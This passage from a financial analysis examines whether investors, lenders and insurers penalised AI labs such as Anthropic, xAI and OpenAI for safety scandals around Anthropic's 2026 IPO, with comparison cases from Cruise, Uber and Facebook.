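Such a promise could cost shareholders more than many scandals. If it delayed all of Anthropic's future cash flow by six months, the company would be worth about 4.5% less at Damodaran's cost of capital of 9.74%, a loss of nearly $70bn on a value of $1.5tn. The shares still closed well above the IPO price that day. Investors may have thought that caution would prevent a worse loss, or doubted that Amodei would slow down.

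### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February 2026 the company had dropped its promise to pause development on its own if necessary. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. Some signatories favoured faster AI development. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, by the organisers' count.

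The statement cast doubt on Anthropic's safety claims, which help sell its products. Khan, the Morningstar analyst, counts the company's safety work among its main advantages over rivals, and most of the demand behind its growth comes from businesses. If those customers had come to believe that the safety claims were empty, the statement could have lowered expected profits. But a bank that uses Claude to write software probably worries less about self-improving AI than about leaked data and faulty code, which the statement barely covered.

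Investors had only hours to respond to the statement. Dina reports that orders had reached almost seven times the number of shares on offer by Sunday 15 November, three days before the statement. Anthropic set the price on the evening of the 18th. Investors can normally reduce or cancel an order until then, so anyone alarmed by the statement could have withdrawn.

Before the statement, Anthropic had been considering a price "well above $80", but it chose $83. The statement might have made some buyers less eager, but AI shares were also falling that week, and $83 was still above the $70 to $78 the company had first advertised.

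### Seven orders for every share

Anthropic raised both the price and the size of the IPO. It had planned to sell 825 million shares, including 23.6 million from its founders. At $74, the middle of the advertised range, these would have brought in $61bn. Instead, it sold 980 million at $83, for $81bn, a third more. The banks then sold another 147 million, which lifted the total to $93.5bn.

The seven chip and cloud companies that bought a further $26bn of shares accepted non-voting stock, according to Oreskovic. Investors who worry about how a company is run often ask for more control. These companies gained none through their shares, although they had other ways to influence Anthropic as its suppliers and customers.

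Anthropic had ample access to capital in November. Investors had read a prospectus that mentioned human extinction and still wanted more shares than the company had planned to sell. For three reasons, this demand does not show that safety concerns had no effect on the price.

Investors exaggerate their orders when they expect to receive only part of what they ask for. If every fund wants a million shares and expects to get a seventh of its order, each asks for seven million. The IPO then attracts orders for seven times the shares on offer, even though real demand only matches supply.

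The figure also excludes funds that never placed an order. If half of all potential buyers stayed away because of safety, orders would have been 14 times the shares on offer with them, instead of the seven times that the banks counted.

Finally, companies usually sell IPO shares for less than investors would pay, so that the price rises on the first day. Anthropic's IPO price was $83, and its shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Suppose they would have closed at $102 without any safety concerns. The scandals would then have cut Anthropic's value by about 5%, or some $90bn. But the IPO would have been heavily oversubscribed at $83 either way.

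Anthropic and its founders gave up almost $16bn by selling shares at $83 that were worth $97 a day later. This is an ordinary cost of an IPO, unrelated to safety, but it is about as large as the loss that might follow an average data breach at a company of this size.

The first-day price is also limited evidence. Anthropic sold only about 6% of its shares in the IPO, counting those that staff and lenders may still receive, so the buyers who most wanted the company could set the price while most potential investors bought nothing. Comparing the two companies' valuations doesn't help much either, because a large part of SpaceX's price was for rockets and satellites. SpaceX, which has the worse safety record, was valued at its IPO at about 95 times its 2025 revenue, compared with about 35 times the past year's revenue for Anthropic.

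### The missing $500bn

Over the summer, investors expected Anthropic to be worth $2tn, according to a Financial Times report that Dina cites. At the IPO price, it was worth 25% less. This shortfall could look like a penalty for Coxon's warning and its aftermath.

The fall in technology shares explains much of the difference. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, had lost 13% since its peak in early October. The size of the gap that remains depends on how strongly Anthropic's value moves with the market:

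| Assumed b | Value predicted from $2tn | IPO price ($1.49tn) compared with prediction | First-day close ($1.75tn) compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.74tn | 14% lower | 1% higher |
| 1.5 | $1.61tn | 7% lower | 9% higher |
| 2 | $1.48tn | 1% higher | 18% higher |

The first-day close is the fairer comparison because companies deliberately set IPO prices low. By that measure, Anthropic did at least as well as the market's fall would predict, which leaves no shortfall to attribute to safety concerns. The calculation is rough because the $2tn was an expectation rather than a price anyone had paid, and investors formed it before the market peaked. Anthropic's growth had also slowed since then, so the shares may have done surprisingly well.

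### Anthropic's shares since 19 November

Anthropic's shares changed direction several times in their first 11 trading days:

| Date | Anthropic's shares | The market |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Open at $111.50, peak at about $115, close just over $97 | US indexes at seven-month lows |
| 20 November | Down more than 10% before trading opens | Technology shares fall again |
| 23 November | Close at about $86 | Nasdaq up more than 6% |
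| 24 November | Fall below $76 | Nvidia down more than 7% by midday |
| 27 November | Up nearly 11% | Nasdaq up 2.3% |
| 30 November | Up 16%, close at $106.45 | |
| 4 December | Record of $124.17, then $114.44 by 9:47am | Nasdaq down 2.4% |

The opening price briefly made Anthropic worth more than the $2tn investors had expected in the summer, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The shares began trading a day after the Center for AI Safety's statement, so there is no earlier market price for comparison, and an event study can't measure the statement's effect.

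#### The fall below the IPO price

The decline on 20 November came during a global sell-off. *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (Venema, 2026) reports that SoftBank fell 14.5% in Tokyo and that the S&P 500 joined the Nasdaq in a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. Bloomberg attributed the falls to three causes, none of them a safety scandal: worries about Nvidia after Huang's removal; the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, which could make data centres harder to approve; and Apple's plans for its own AI agent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

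Analysts who spoke to Reuters that day talked about the price. Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trading at about 40 times its sales over the past 12 months, and quoted Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook as saying its planned growth was "largely priced in". Tejal Patel of SOC Investment Group, which had criticised SpaceX's filing in the spring, warned that the shares might be more volatile than those of other new listings. She didn't mention safety in the quoted remarks.

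Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 IPO price for the first time on 24 November, their fourth day of trading. SpaceX's shares had taken 21 trading days to fall below their IPO price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), which drew on CNBC and TechCrunch, reported that the cause was not clear. The two outlets disagreed about the rest of the market, with CNBC finding that most large AI companies had gained and TechCrunch pointing to Nvidia's fall.

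The Center for AI Safety's list had passed 1,000 names by the same day, but none of these reports connected the two. Because the signatures accumulated gradually, the news was also unlikely to cause a sudden drop.

Judging by option prices, traders expected Anthropic's shares to vary by 96% over a year, or about 6% a day (96%/√252, for about 252 trading days a year). This matches the most volatile case in the earlier calculation, in which a one-day fall had to exceed about 12% to be statistically significant. The fall on 24 November erased some $200bn of Anthropic's value, but at its worst it was 12% to 13%, so it was barely distinguishable from ordinary trading.

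#### The recovery

Anthropic's shares gained nearly 11% on 27 November, when investors returned from Thanksgiving and bought AI shares that had fallen a long way, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). They rose another 16% on the next trading day, to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which cites CNBC.

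*"AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등"···앤트로픽, 하루 새 시총 252조원 증가* (김, 2026) gives one of two explanations for that second jump, crediting Anthropic's willingness to slow development for safety. If that were right, it would be the first time investors had visibly rewarded a lab for caution. But Amodei had made his promise 11 days earlier, and the shares had since lost a quarter of their value and recovered.

*Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) gives a better explanation. Reuters reported that day that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Rumours were already circulating that an AI lab had found a way to break widely used encryption. The timing fits this explanation, although Tangermann says other factors also played a part.

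On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and saw no immediate threat to the public. If the traders who bought shares on 30 November had guessed something like this, they bought because of a discovery that could endanger people. A dangerous ability can raise a lab's value when investors take it as proof that the lab's models are ahead of competitors'.

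Anthropic's shares reached $124.17 early on 4 December, 50% above the IPO price, then fell within minutes to 5.5% below the previous day's close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), which gave no cause for the fall. AI shares fell heavily that day because OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, and Nvidia lost almost 8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12% in afternoon trading, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Investors were asking whether AI could earn enough to pay for its data centres.

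*IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) reports that Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq 100. Funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares, whatever their managers think of its safety record. They would also have to keep most of those shares after a scandal, which would make it harder for other investors to lower the price by selling.

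## What lenders and insurers charge

Shareholders and lenders can both lose all the money they put into a lab. If the lab thrives, shareholders collect the gains, but lenders never earn more than the agreed interest. Suppose a lab is worth $100bn and owes $20bn. Releasing a model with less testing would give it a 90% chance of being worth $150bn and a 10% chance of being worth nothing. On average, the shareholders' stake would rise from $80bn to $117bn (90% of $130bn), while the lenders' claim would fall from $20bn to $18bn.

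Lenders can charge for that danger. On a one-year loan, a lender breaks even on average at an interest rate of

i = (f + p(1 − R)) / (1 − p)

where f is the return on a safe government bond, p is the chance of default and R is the share of the loan that the lender recovers after a default. With f at 4%, R at 40% and p at 2%, the rate is 5.3%. If a scandal raises p to 3%, the rate becomes 6.0%. Lenders would notice a rise of 0.7 percentage points, whereas an extra 1% chance of ruin lowers a share price by only about 1%, which is easy to miss.

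Lenders have little reason to react to smaller scandals. If a lab that owed $20bn fell in value from $100bn to $90bn, its shareholders would lose $10bn, but it could still easily repay its debt.

The table gives the main known terms. SOFR is an American benchmark rate for overnight loans backed by government bonds.

| Date | Borrower | Amount | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $4bn credit line | SOFR + 1 point |
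| June 2025 | xAI | $5bn | SOFR + 7 points, or about 12% |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | $25bn | up to 6.65% |
| Mid-2026 | Company leasing chips to Anthropic | $35bn | 5.75% (senior), about 8.5% (junior) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $15bn credit line | benchmark + 0.75 to 1.25 points with an investment-grade rating |
| October to November 2026 | Company leasing chips to SpaceX | $44bn | about 7.75% to 8.75% |

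### xAI's 12% debt

xAI paid far more than a typical risky borrower in June 2025. It sold a floating-rate loan, a fixed-rate loan and secured bonds, which give lenders a claim on particular assets if the company doesn't pay. Tracy, Wang and Barbuscia reported for Reuters that the fixed-rate debt yielded roughly 12%. The average yield on junk bonds, those rated below investment grade, was 7.6%, according to AllMind. On $5bn, the difference comes to $220m a year.

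Investors ordered 1.5 times the debt xAI offered, against 2.5 to 3 times in a typical junk-bond sale. Demand was weak, but Morgan Stanley, which arranged the deal, could still call it oversubscribed, as Reuters noted. The bank also argued that mixing debt with equity lowered xAI's overall cost of capital, according to Verdict. At these rates, that is true only if xAI's shareholders required a return of more than about 12%.

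Lenders worried that xAI had no credit rating and no history of profit, according to Catenaa's *Musk’s xAI Closes $5 Billion Debt Deal Despite Modest Demand* (2025). They also remembered the loans behind Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, which banks struggled to sell to investors. AllMind reported that some lenders declined to take part, partly because of Musk's track record. That objection was apparently to his conduct as a borrower, not to how xAI tests its AI.

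The 12% rate can't reflect Grok's antisemitic posts, because xAI had the money about a week before they appeared. It launched the debt sale on 2 June and asked for commitments by 17 June, according to Fortune (2025). Grok had already made its unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in May, but the lenders' reported reasons don't include them.

### Cheaper loans under SpaceX, then dearer ones

SpaceX borrowed at little more than half xAI's rate a year later, after both of the Grok scandals. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had rated it in the BBB tier, the lowest of investment grade, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026). *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that investors ordered $89bn of bonds when SpaceX offered up to $25bn to repay a temporary loan. Income from rockets and satellites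 now backed the debt, so the lower rate doesn't mean that lenders had stopped caring about Grok.

Sceptics pointed out that SpaceX was spending heavily, burning cash and relying on future growth, according to The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026). SpaceX's bonds fell in price after the sale, so later buyers earned a higher yield.

By October SpaceX had to pay more to borrow than it had in June. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, expected it to pay about 8.3% on the lowest-rated part of a new deal and 7.75% on a safer part backed by chips. Four days later, Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*, put the rate on the most expensive part at up to 8.75%, about two percentage points more than on SpaceX's costliest bonds in June.

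The "fears" were probably about whether AI spending would pay off. DiMauro and Hoffman published their report on 22 October, the day of the sharp fall in American technology shares. Part of the two-point gap could also reflect the different structures of the two deals. SpaceX itself issued the June bonds, while in the second deal an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo is buying the chips and leasing them to SpaceX.

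No new Grok scandal explains the increase either. The sexualised images were ten months old by then, and Virginia and Oregon did not sue over them until three days after the final pricing on 20 November. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) reports that lenders also wanted more of the debt than the arrangers had planned to sell, so the deal grew from $40bn to about $44bn. MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) reports that Musk credited SpaceX's varied businesses and investment-grade rating.

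### What Anthropic's lenders worry about

Anthropic's first large chip deal shows the most that lenders could have been charging for its safety risks. A separate company borrowed about $35bn to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29bn of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. About $4.4bn of junior debt, which is repaid only after the senior debt, exposed lenders directly to Anthropic. The junior debt yielded about 8.5% and the senior debt 5.75%, according to 许 (2026), *Anthropic信用评级曝光*.

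Lenders therefore wanted an extra 2.75 percentage points for relying on Anthropic instead of Broadcom and for being paid later. Any charge for safety was only part of that gap, unless AI risk had also raised the senior rate. If 5.75% replaces the safe return in the break-even formula, the gap would compensate lenders for a default risk of about 4% a year from all causes.

The small rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, three months before Jacob Coxon resigned. Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue and adjusted operating income but not its free cash flow, so the analysts used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. Limited disclosure is a more common reason for a cautious rating than fear of AI.

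Bond fund managers expect the three main agencies to choose a rating in the BB range as well, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). They worry that Anthropic may not generate enough cash to meet its $900.9bn of spending commitments, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) reported. Only $70.7bn falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic had twice that in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before its IPO. The danger for lenders comes later, since $451.6bn falls due by the end of 2030.

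Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, thought Anthropic's current debts were low enough for an investment-grade rating, according to 董 (2026), in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”*. He expected the rating to depend on the payment schedule, the company's short history and its circular dealings with suppliers, none of which is a safety concern.

After Coxon's resignation, the investment firm Blackstone told investors that Anthropic might fall short of the investment-grade rating Blackstone had expected, according to EconoTimes' *Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). Anthropic's growing lease commitments are a likelier reason for the change than the resignation. The news came out on 30 October, seven weeks after Coxon's posts but only four days after Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which showed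 that its commitments under leases that had not yet begun had grown from about $50bn to $321bn in six months.

Banks increased Anthropic's credit line from about $3bn to $15bn in September, the month Coxon resigned, though they had probably agreed on most of the terms earlier. Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points over the benchmark with an A rating, and 1.25 points with a BBB− rating, the lowest investment grade. If it borrowed the full $15bn, the difference would be $75m a year. A safety scandal would change this rate only if the rating agencies changed Anthropic's rating because of it.

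A second chip deal may provide a better test of Coxon's effect. According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026), the banks planned $42bn of senior debt and $18bn of junior debt, and intended to sell the junior debt after the IPO. Its yield can then be compared with the 8.5% on the first deal, although the fall in AI shares since that deal will make Coxon's effect harder to isolate.

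Anthropic can also borrow up to $77bn from Amazon, Broadcom and Alphabet through notes that convert into shares. These lenders can profit if the shares rise, so they have less reason than ordinary lenders to worry about Anthropic taking risks. They also sell Anthropic chips or computing power.

### OpenAI's credit line

OpenAI obtained cheap credit soon after some of its most prominent safety researchers left. CNBC reported in October 2024 that banks had given it an unsecured $4bn credit line at one percentage point over SOFR. Jan Leike, one of those researchers, had resigned less than five months earlier. Both OpenAI and xAI were losing money, but xAI paid seven points over SOFR in June 2025.

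That gap doesn't measure how much lenders trusted each lab's safety work, because banks often offer cheap credit lines to companies that may later hire them for an IPO, while the buyers of xAI's debt could earn only the interest. In September 2026, bankers were also pressing the rating agencies to give OpenAI and Anthropic investment-grade ratings quickly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026).

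No lender or rating agency has publicly tied any of these companies' rates or ratings to a particular safety scandal. They cite spending, cash flow, short histories, thin disclosure and, for xAI, Musk's record. Safety could still matter indirectly if it affects cash flow.

### Insurers pull back

Insurers, like lenders, collect a fixed payment and can lose far more, but they have been more open about their fear of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion.

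Those exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, but some of the cost can pass to the labs. A customer whose insurer won't cover an AI error may ask the lab to promise to pay for it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it has made some such promises without a cap, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon. According to PYMNTS, another source put the amount "significantly lower". At an illustrative $5m per death, $300m would cover claims for 60 deaths. It would cover a fifth of the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement.

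Copyright claims account for much of the insurers' concern. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentioned both the copyright suits against OpenAI and the Raine family's lawsuit, but discussed billions in possible damages only for the copyright suits. Reuters (2025) reported that Anthropic was already paying part of its settlement from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers as a whole lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models.

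Deaths linked to chatbots have added to the concern. In February 2026 S&P Global quoted the head of Testudo, which insures against AI claims, as saying many insurers didn't know they might be exposed to lawsuits like those over ChatGPT and suicide. Testudo has an interest in saying so because it sells the cover that other insurers may drop.

Insurance could quickly make a scandal expensive. According to LawAI, insurers can raise a careless company's premium, demand audits or refuse to pay after gross negligence. But no insurer has publicly linked a lab's premium to a safety scandal. Anthropic warned of rising costs for insurance that protects its directors and executives against lawsuits, but most companies pay more for this insurance when they go public.

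### The arithmetic of self-insurance

A company that can't buy enough insurance can set money aside instead. OpenAI discussed using investors' money this way, perhaps through a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its owner). It had raised roughly $60bn at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

Suppose investors require 12% on that $60bn, and OpenAI puts $6bn into government bonds that earn 4%. The investors still expect $7.2bn a year, of which the reserve supplies $0.24bn. The other $54bn must therefore earn

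(12% × 60 − 4% × 6) / 54 ≈ 12.9%

The $6bn reserve costs OpenAI $480m a year in lost returns, at 8%, whether or not anyone makes a claim. If the chance of a $6bn claim is 2% a year, the expected annual loss is $120m. An insurer could charge double that, $240m, and still cost half as much as the reserve, because it can use the same capital to back many policies. It can do so only if the claims don't all arrive together, but one faulty model could harm thousands of people at once.

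The calculation assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have invested the $6bn profitably. Anthropic had $112.4bn in cash at the end of June 2026, so setting aside a few billion for claims would have cost it almost nothing until it needed the money for chips.

Neither insurance nor a reserve would fully cover the worst cases. Anthropic warned that it might lack "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Liberty's head of cyber insurance called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*).

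The law also limits what investors can lose. If an AI disaster caused $5tn of damage and the lab responsible was worth $1.5tn, its shareholders would lose at most $1.5tn, and the victims or governments would bear most of the rest. If such a disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected damage would be $5bn a year, of which shareholders would bear at most $1.5bn. Even investors who judged the danger perfectly would have no financial reason to charge the lab for the other $3.5bn.

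## Cases in which investors did withdraw or cut the price

Some technology companies have lost funding or sold shares cheaply after a safety scandal, though lenders have not publicly tied an AI lab's interest rate to one. The closest case to AI safety is Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after a serious accident.

### The accident and the missing facts

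On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In briefings that day, Cruise's staff played officials a video and waited for questions. Connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not mention it. Executives were preoccupied with press reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision.

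California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused the company of leaving out the dragging and cited an "unreasonable risk to public safety" (Mathews, 2024).

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead, but it had interviewed only Cruise's side. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the federal road-safety regulator a false report to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

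### GM reduces its spending

Cruise recalled all its driverless cars in November 2023 and stopped testing on American public roads. Its chief executive left, and in December the company cut 24% of its jobs.

Employees also lost money on their shares. Since 2022 they had been able to sell some every quarter to GM and other investors. According to Bensinger and Jin, Cruise suspended these sales after the accident, then promised a new offer to buy shares when staff complained about tax bills based on the old, higher valuation. Bensinger (2024), in *Exclusive-GM's Cruise valuation slashed by more than half, adding to woes*, reported that an outside appraiser valued the shares at $11.80 in February 2024, down 51% from $24.27 a quarter earlier.

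Delay would explain only part of a drop that large. If investors require a 20% annual return from such a risky company, postponing all its profits by 14 months lowers its value by 19%. The appraiser presumably also thought Cruise had become less likely to succeed. If the chance of success fell from 50% to 30%, the two changes together would cut the value by about 51%. These inputs are invented, but they show how a scandal can halve a company's value without large fines.

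GM reduced its funding for Cruise in steps. In November 2023 its chief executive, Mary Barra, spoke of saving hundreds of millions of dollars, and in early 2024 GM raised the cut to about $1bn, according to heise online's *GM pays robotaxi subsidiary Cruise 850 million dollars and builds fewer e-cars*. Cruise had lost $2.7bn in 2023, and GM expected to spend about $1.7bn on it in 2024, Smart Cities Dive reported. Barra was also considering outside investors. In June 2024 GM put in $850m to give itself time to decide what to do, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

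On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and use Cruise's engineers to develop driving technology for its own cars. It expected to save more than $1bn a year. GM (2025) later reported $0.5bn in charges from the decision.

### Weighing GM's explanation

GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi development because of the time and resources needed to expand the business, and growing competition (GM, 2024). Its finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told analysts that GM had talked to potential investors but found no option that suited its shareholders, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

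 Those talks might have failed because outsiders offered too little, but S&P Global quotes no offers or prices.

Other carmakers gave up on robotaxis without a scandal. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, in October 2022 after it failed to find new investors, and Ford wrote off $2.7bn, according to Fortune (2022). Cruise was expensive for GM too, at $2bn a year, or a third of GM's 2024 net income of $6.0bn. GM kept funding Cruise for a year after the accident, which suggests that the scandal was not its only reason for stopping.

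But the accident made both of GM's stated problems worse. Cruise had been the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and had planned to expand to nearly a dozen cities. After the accident, it went more than a year without a driverless service and spent well over $1bn in that time, while its main rival, Alphabet's Waymo, kept expanding. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, also found the accident hard to ignore as a cause. GM might have given up eventually anyway, but the suspension delayed Cruise, and GM was no longer willing to fund the extra time.

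The direct penalties came to about 0.1% of the $10bn GM had invested. Cruise paid the pedestrian more than $8m, according to Fortune, and its fines were about $2m. Research on reputational loss suggests that harm to third parties costs a company little beyond the legal bill. The pedestrian was a third party, not a Cruise customer, but her injury was still ruinous for Cruise because a regulator could stop its cars on her behalf.

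#### Waymo as a comparison

Waymo raised $16bn at a valuation of $126bn in February 2026, which suggests that investors had not abandoned robotaxis in general. Federal regulators had opened an investigation the week before, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school (Bhandari, 2026). Waymo had also recalled its software in December because some cars failed to stop for school buses, according to The Robot Report.

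Investors had reasons to treat Waymo differently. The child's injuries were minor, and Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reported a 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo also had a much richer parent company, Alphabet, which was to supply $13bn of the $16bn, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026), leaving about $3bn for outside investors.

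In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Days later, the company issued two recalls (Sinkewicz (2026), *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, some of which had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had borrowed $5bn in October, before the ban, at 5.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate (Dina (2026), *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*), so the loan doesn't show how lenders view the ban.

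### Uber's year of scandals

Uber, the ride-hailing company, had many investors and kept operating through its scandals in 2017. Most concerned its conduct rather than the safety of its technology:

- In January, hundreds of thousands of people stopped using the app during a campaign called #DeleteUber, which began when Uber kept serving a New York airport during a taxi drivers' protest.
- In February, the former engineer Susan Fowler described sexual harassment at the company, and Waymo sued Uber over stolen trade secrets.
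- In March, The New York Times revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to avoid officials who were trying to catch its drivers breaking local rules.
- In September, London refused to renew Uber's licence, though Uber could keep operating while it appealed.
- In November, Uber admitted that it had hidden a 2016 hack affecting 57 million people.

In June 2017, five large Uber investors, including Benchmark and Fidelity, demanded that the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign. They held about 40% of the votes, and he stepped down within a day. OpenAI's investors had no such votes in 2023, when they used their influence to bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had fired.

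### SoftBank's two prices

A group led by SoftBank offered $32.96 a share for existing Uber shares in November 2017, according to Fortune (2017). The offer valued Uber at $48bn, about 30% less than its previous valuation of $68.5bn. The group also bought $1.25bn of new shares at roughly the old valuation.

The SoftBank-led group invested about $9bn and received around 17.5% of Uber, according to BloombergQuint's *Uber Investors to Sell Stock in $9 Billion SoftBank-Led Deal* (2017). If $7.75bn bought shares at a $48bn valuation and $1.25bn at $69bn, the average valuation was about $50bn. That average is closer than either published price to what SoftBank thought Uber was worth.

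The two prices were for different things. The new shares were preferred shares, whose owners usually get their money back first if someone buys the company cheaply. The money paid for them also went to Uber, which could use it to grow.

Shareholders had few other ways to sell their shares, and the earliest investors could accept a 30% discount and still make a very large profit. Shareholders offered to sell more than 20% of the company, more than SoftBank's group bought, so SoftBank did not need to raise its bid.

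Uber also had reasons to protect the price of its new shares. According to Cheddar, the journalist Dan Primack said the "unofficial" reason for keeping the old price was that Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund had paid it in 2016. Wolf Street's *Turns out, Uber Shareholders Are Eager to Sell at 30% Discount* (2017) argued that the small purchase of new shares only preserved the illusion of the old valuation.

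Preserving that valuation cost SoftBank roughly $380m, much less than the $3.4bn or so it saved on the existing shares. At the lower price, the new shares it bought for $1.25bn would have cost about $870m. CNNMoney reported that SoftBank would put in new money only if it could also buy at least 14% of the company from insiders.

The sellers therefore bore most of the discount, while Uber itself raised money at the old price. Anyone who looked only at that round would have concluded that the scandals had no effect, so tender offers are a useful check on AI labs' headline valuations. OpenAI's tender offer in October 2025 showed no sign of a hidden discount like Uber's.

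#### How much of the discount was due to scandal

The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that experts considered a 30% discount steep even for existing shares and blamed Uber's run of setbacks. If a discount of 10% to 20% would have been normal, the rest of the discount amounted to between $7bn and $14bn. Some of that also reflected Uber's heavy losses and an old valuation that may have been too high. Uber went public in May 2019 at $45 a share, still 8% less than investors had paid in 2016.

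The 30% could also understate the damage. The total value of Uber's bookings grew by 79% in 2017, which would normally have raised its valuation. The valuation of Lyft, its American rival, rose by a third, from $7.5bn in April 2017 to $10bn, before new investment, in October. If Uber's had risen as much, it would have reached $91bn, and SoftBank's price was 47% below that. But Lyft gained partly because Uber's customers switched, so the comparison exaggerates the loss. The scandals probably cost Uber at least several billion dollars, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

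SoftBank also obtained changes in how Uber was run. According to BusinessLive (2017), the board would grow from 11 to 17 directors, some early shareholders would lose voting power, and Kalanick would have less influence. These changes addressed the scandals more directly than the price did, because investors blamed many of Uber's problems on Kalanick's control.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

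In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook's shares fell 6.8% on the next trading day, and by 27 March they had fallen 18%, from $185.09 to $152.22. The S&P 500 fell about 5% over the same period. With a beta of 1.2, Facebook would have been expected to fall about 6%, so the abnormal loss was about 12%, or more than $60bn.

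Facebook's shares were back above $185 by 10 May. The company had reported 49% higher revenue for the first quarter. Most of that quarter came before the scandal, but revenue still grew 42% in the next one. Advertisers had few other places to reach so many people, and most users stayed.

Facebook's shares fell much further on 26 July, losing 19% in a day, or about $119bn in market value, after the company warned that revenue growth would slow sharply and costs would rise. The scandal may have contributed, because Facebook was spending more on security and giving users more control over their data. But the company also blamed currency movements and a shift to new formats that earned less from advertising. Investors reacted far more strongly to doubts about growth than to the scandal, which they had forgiven within two months while sales were growing.

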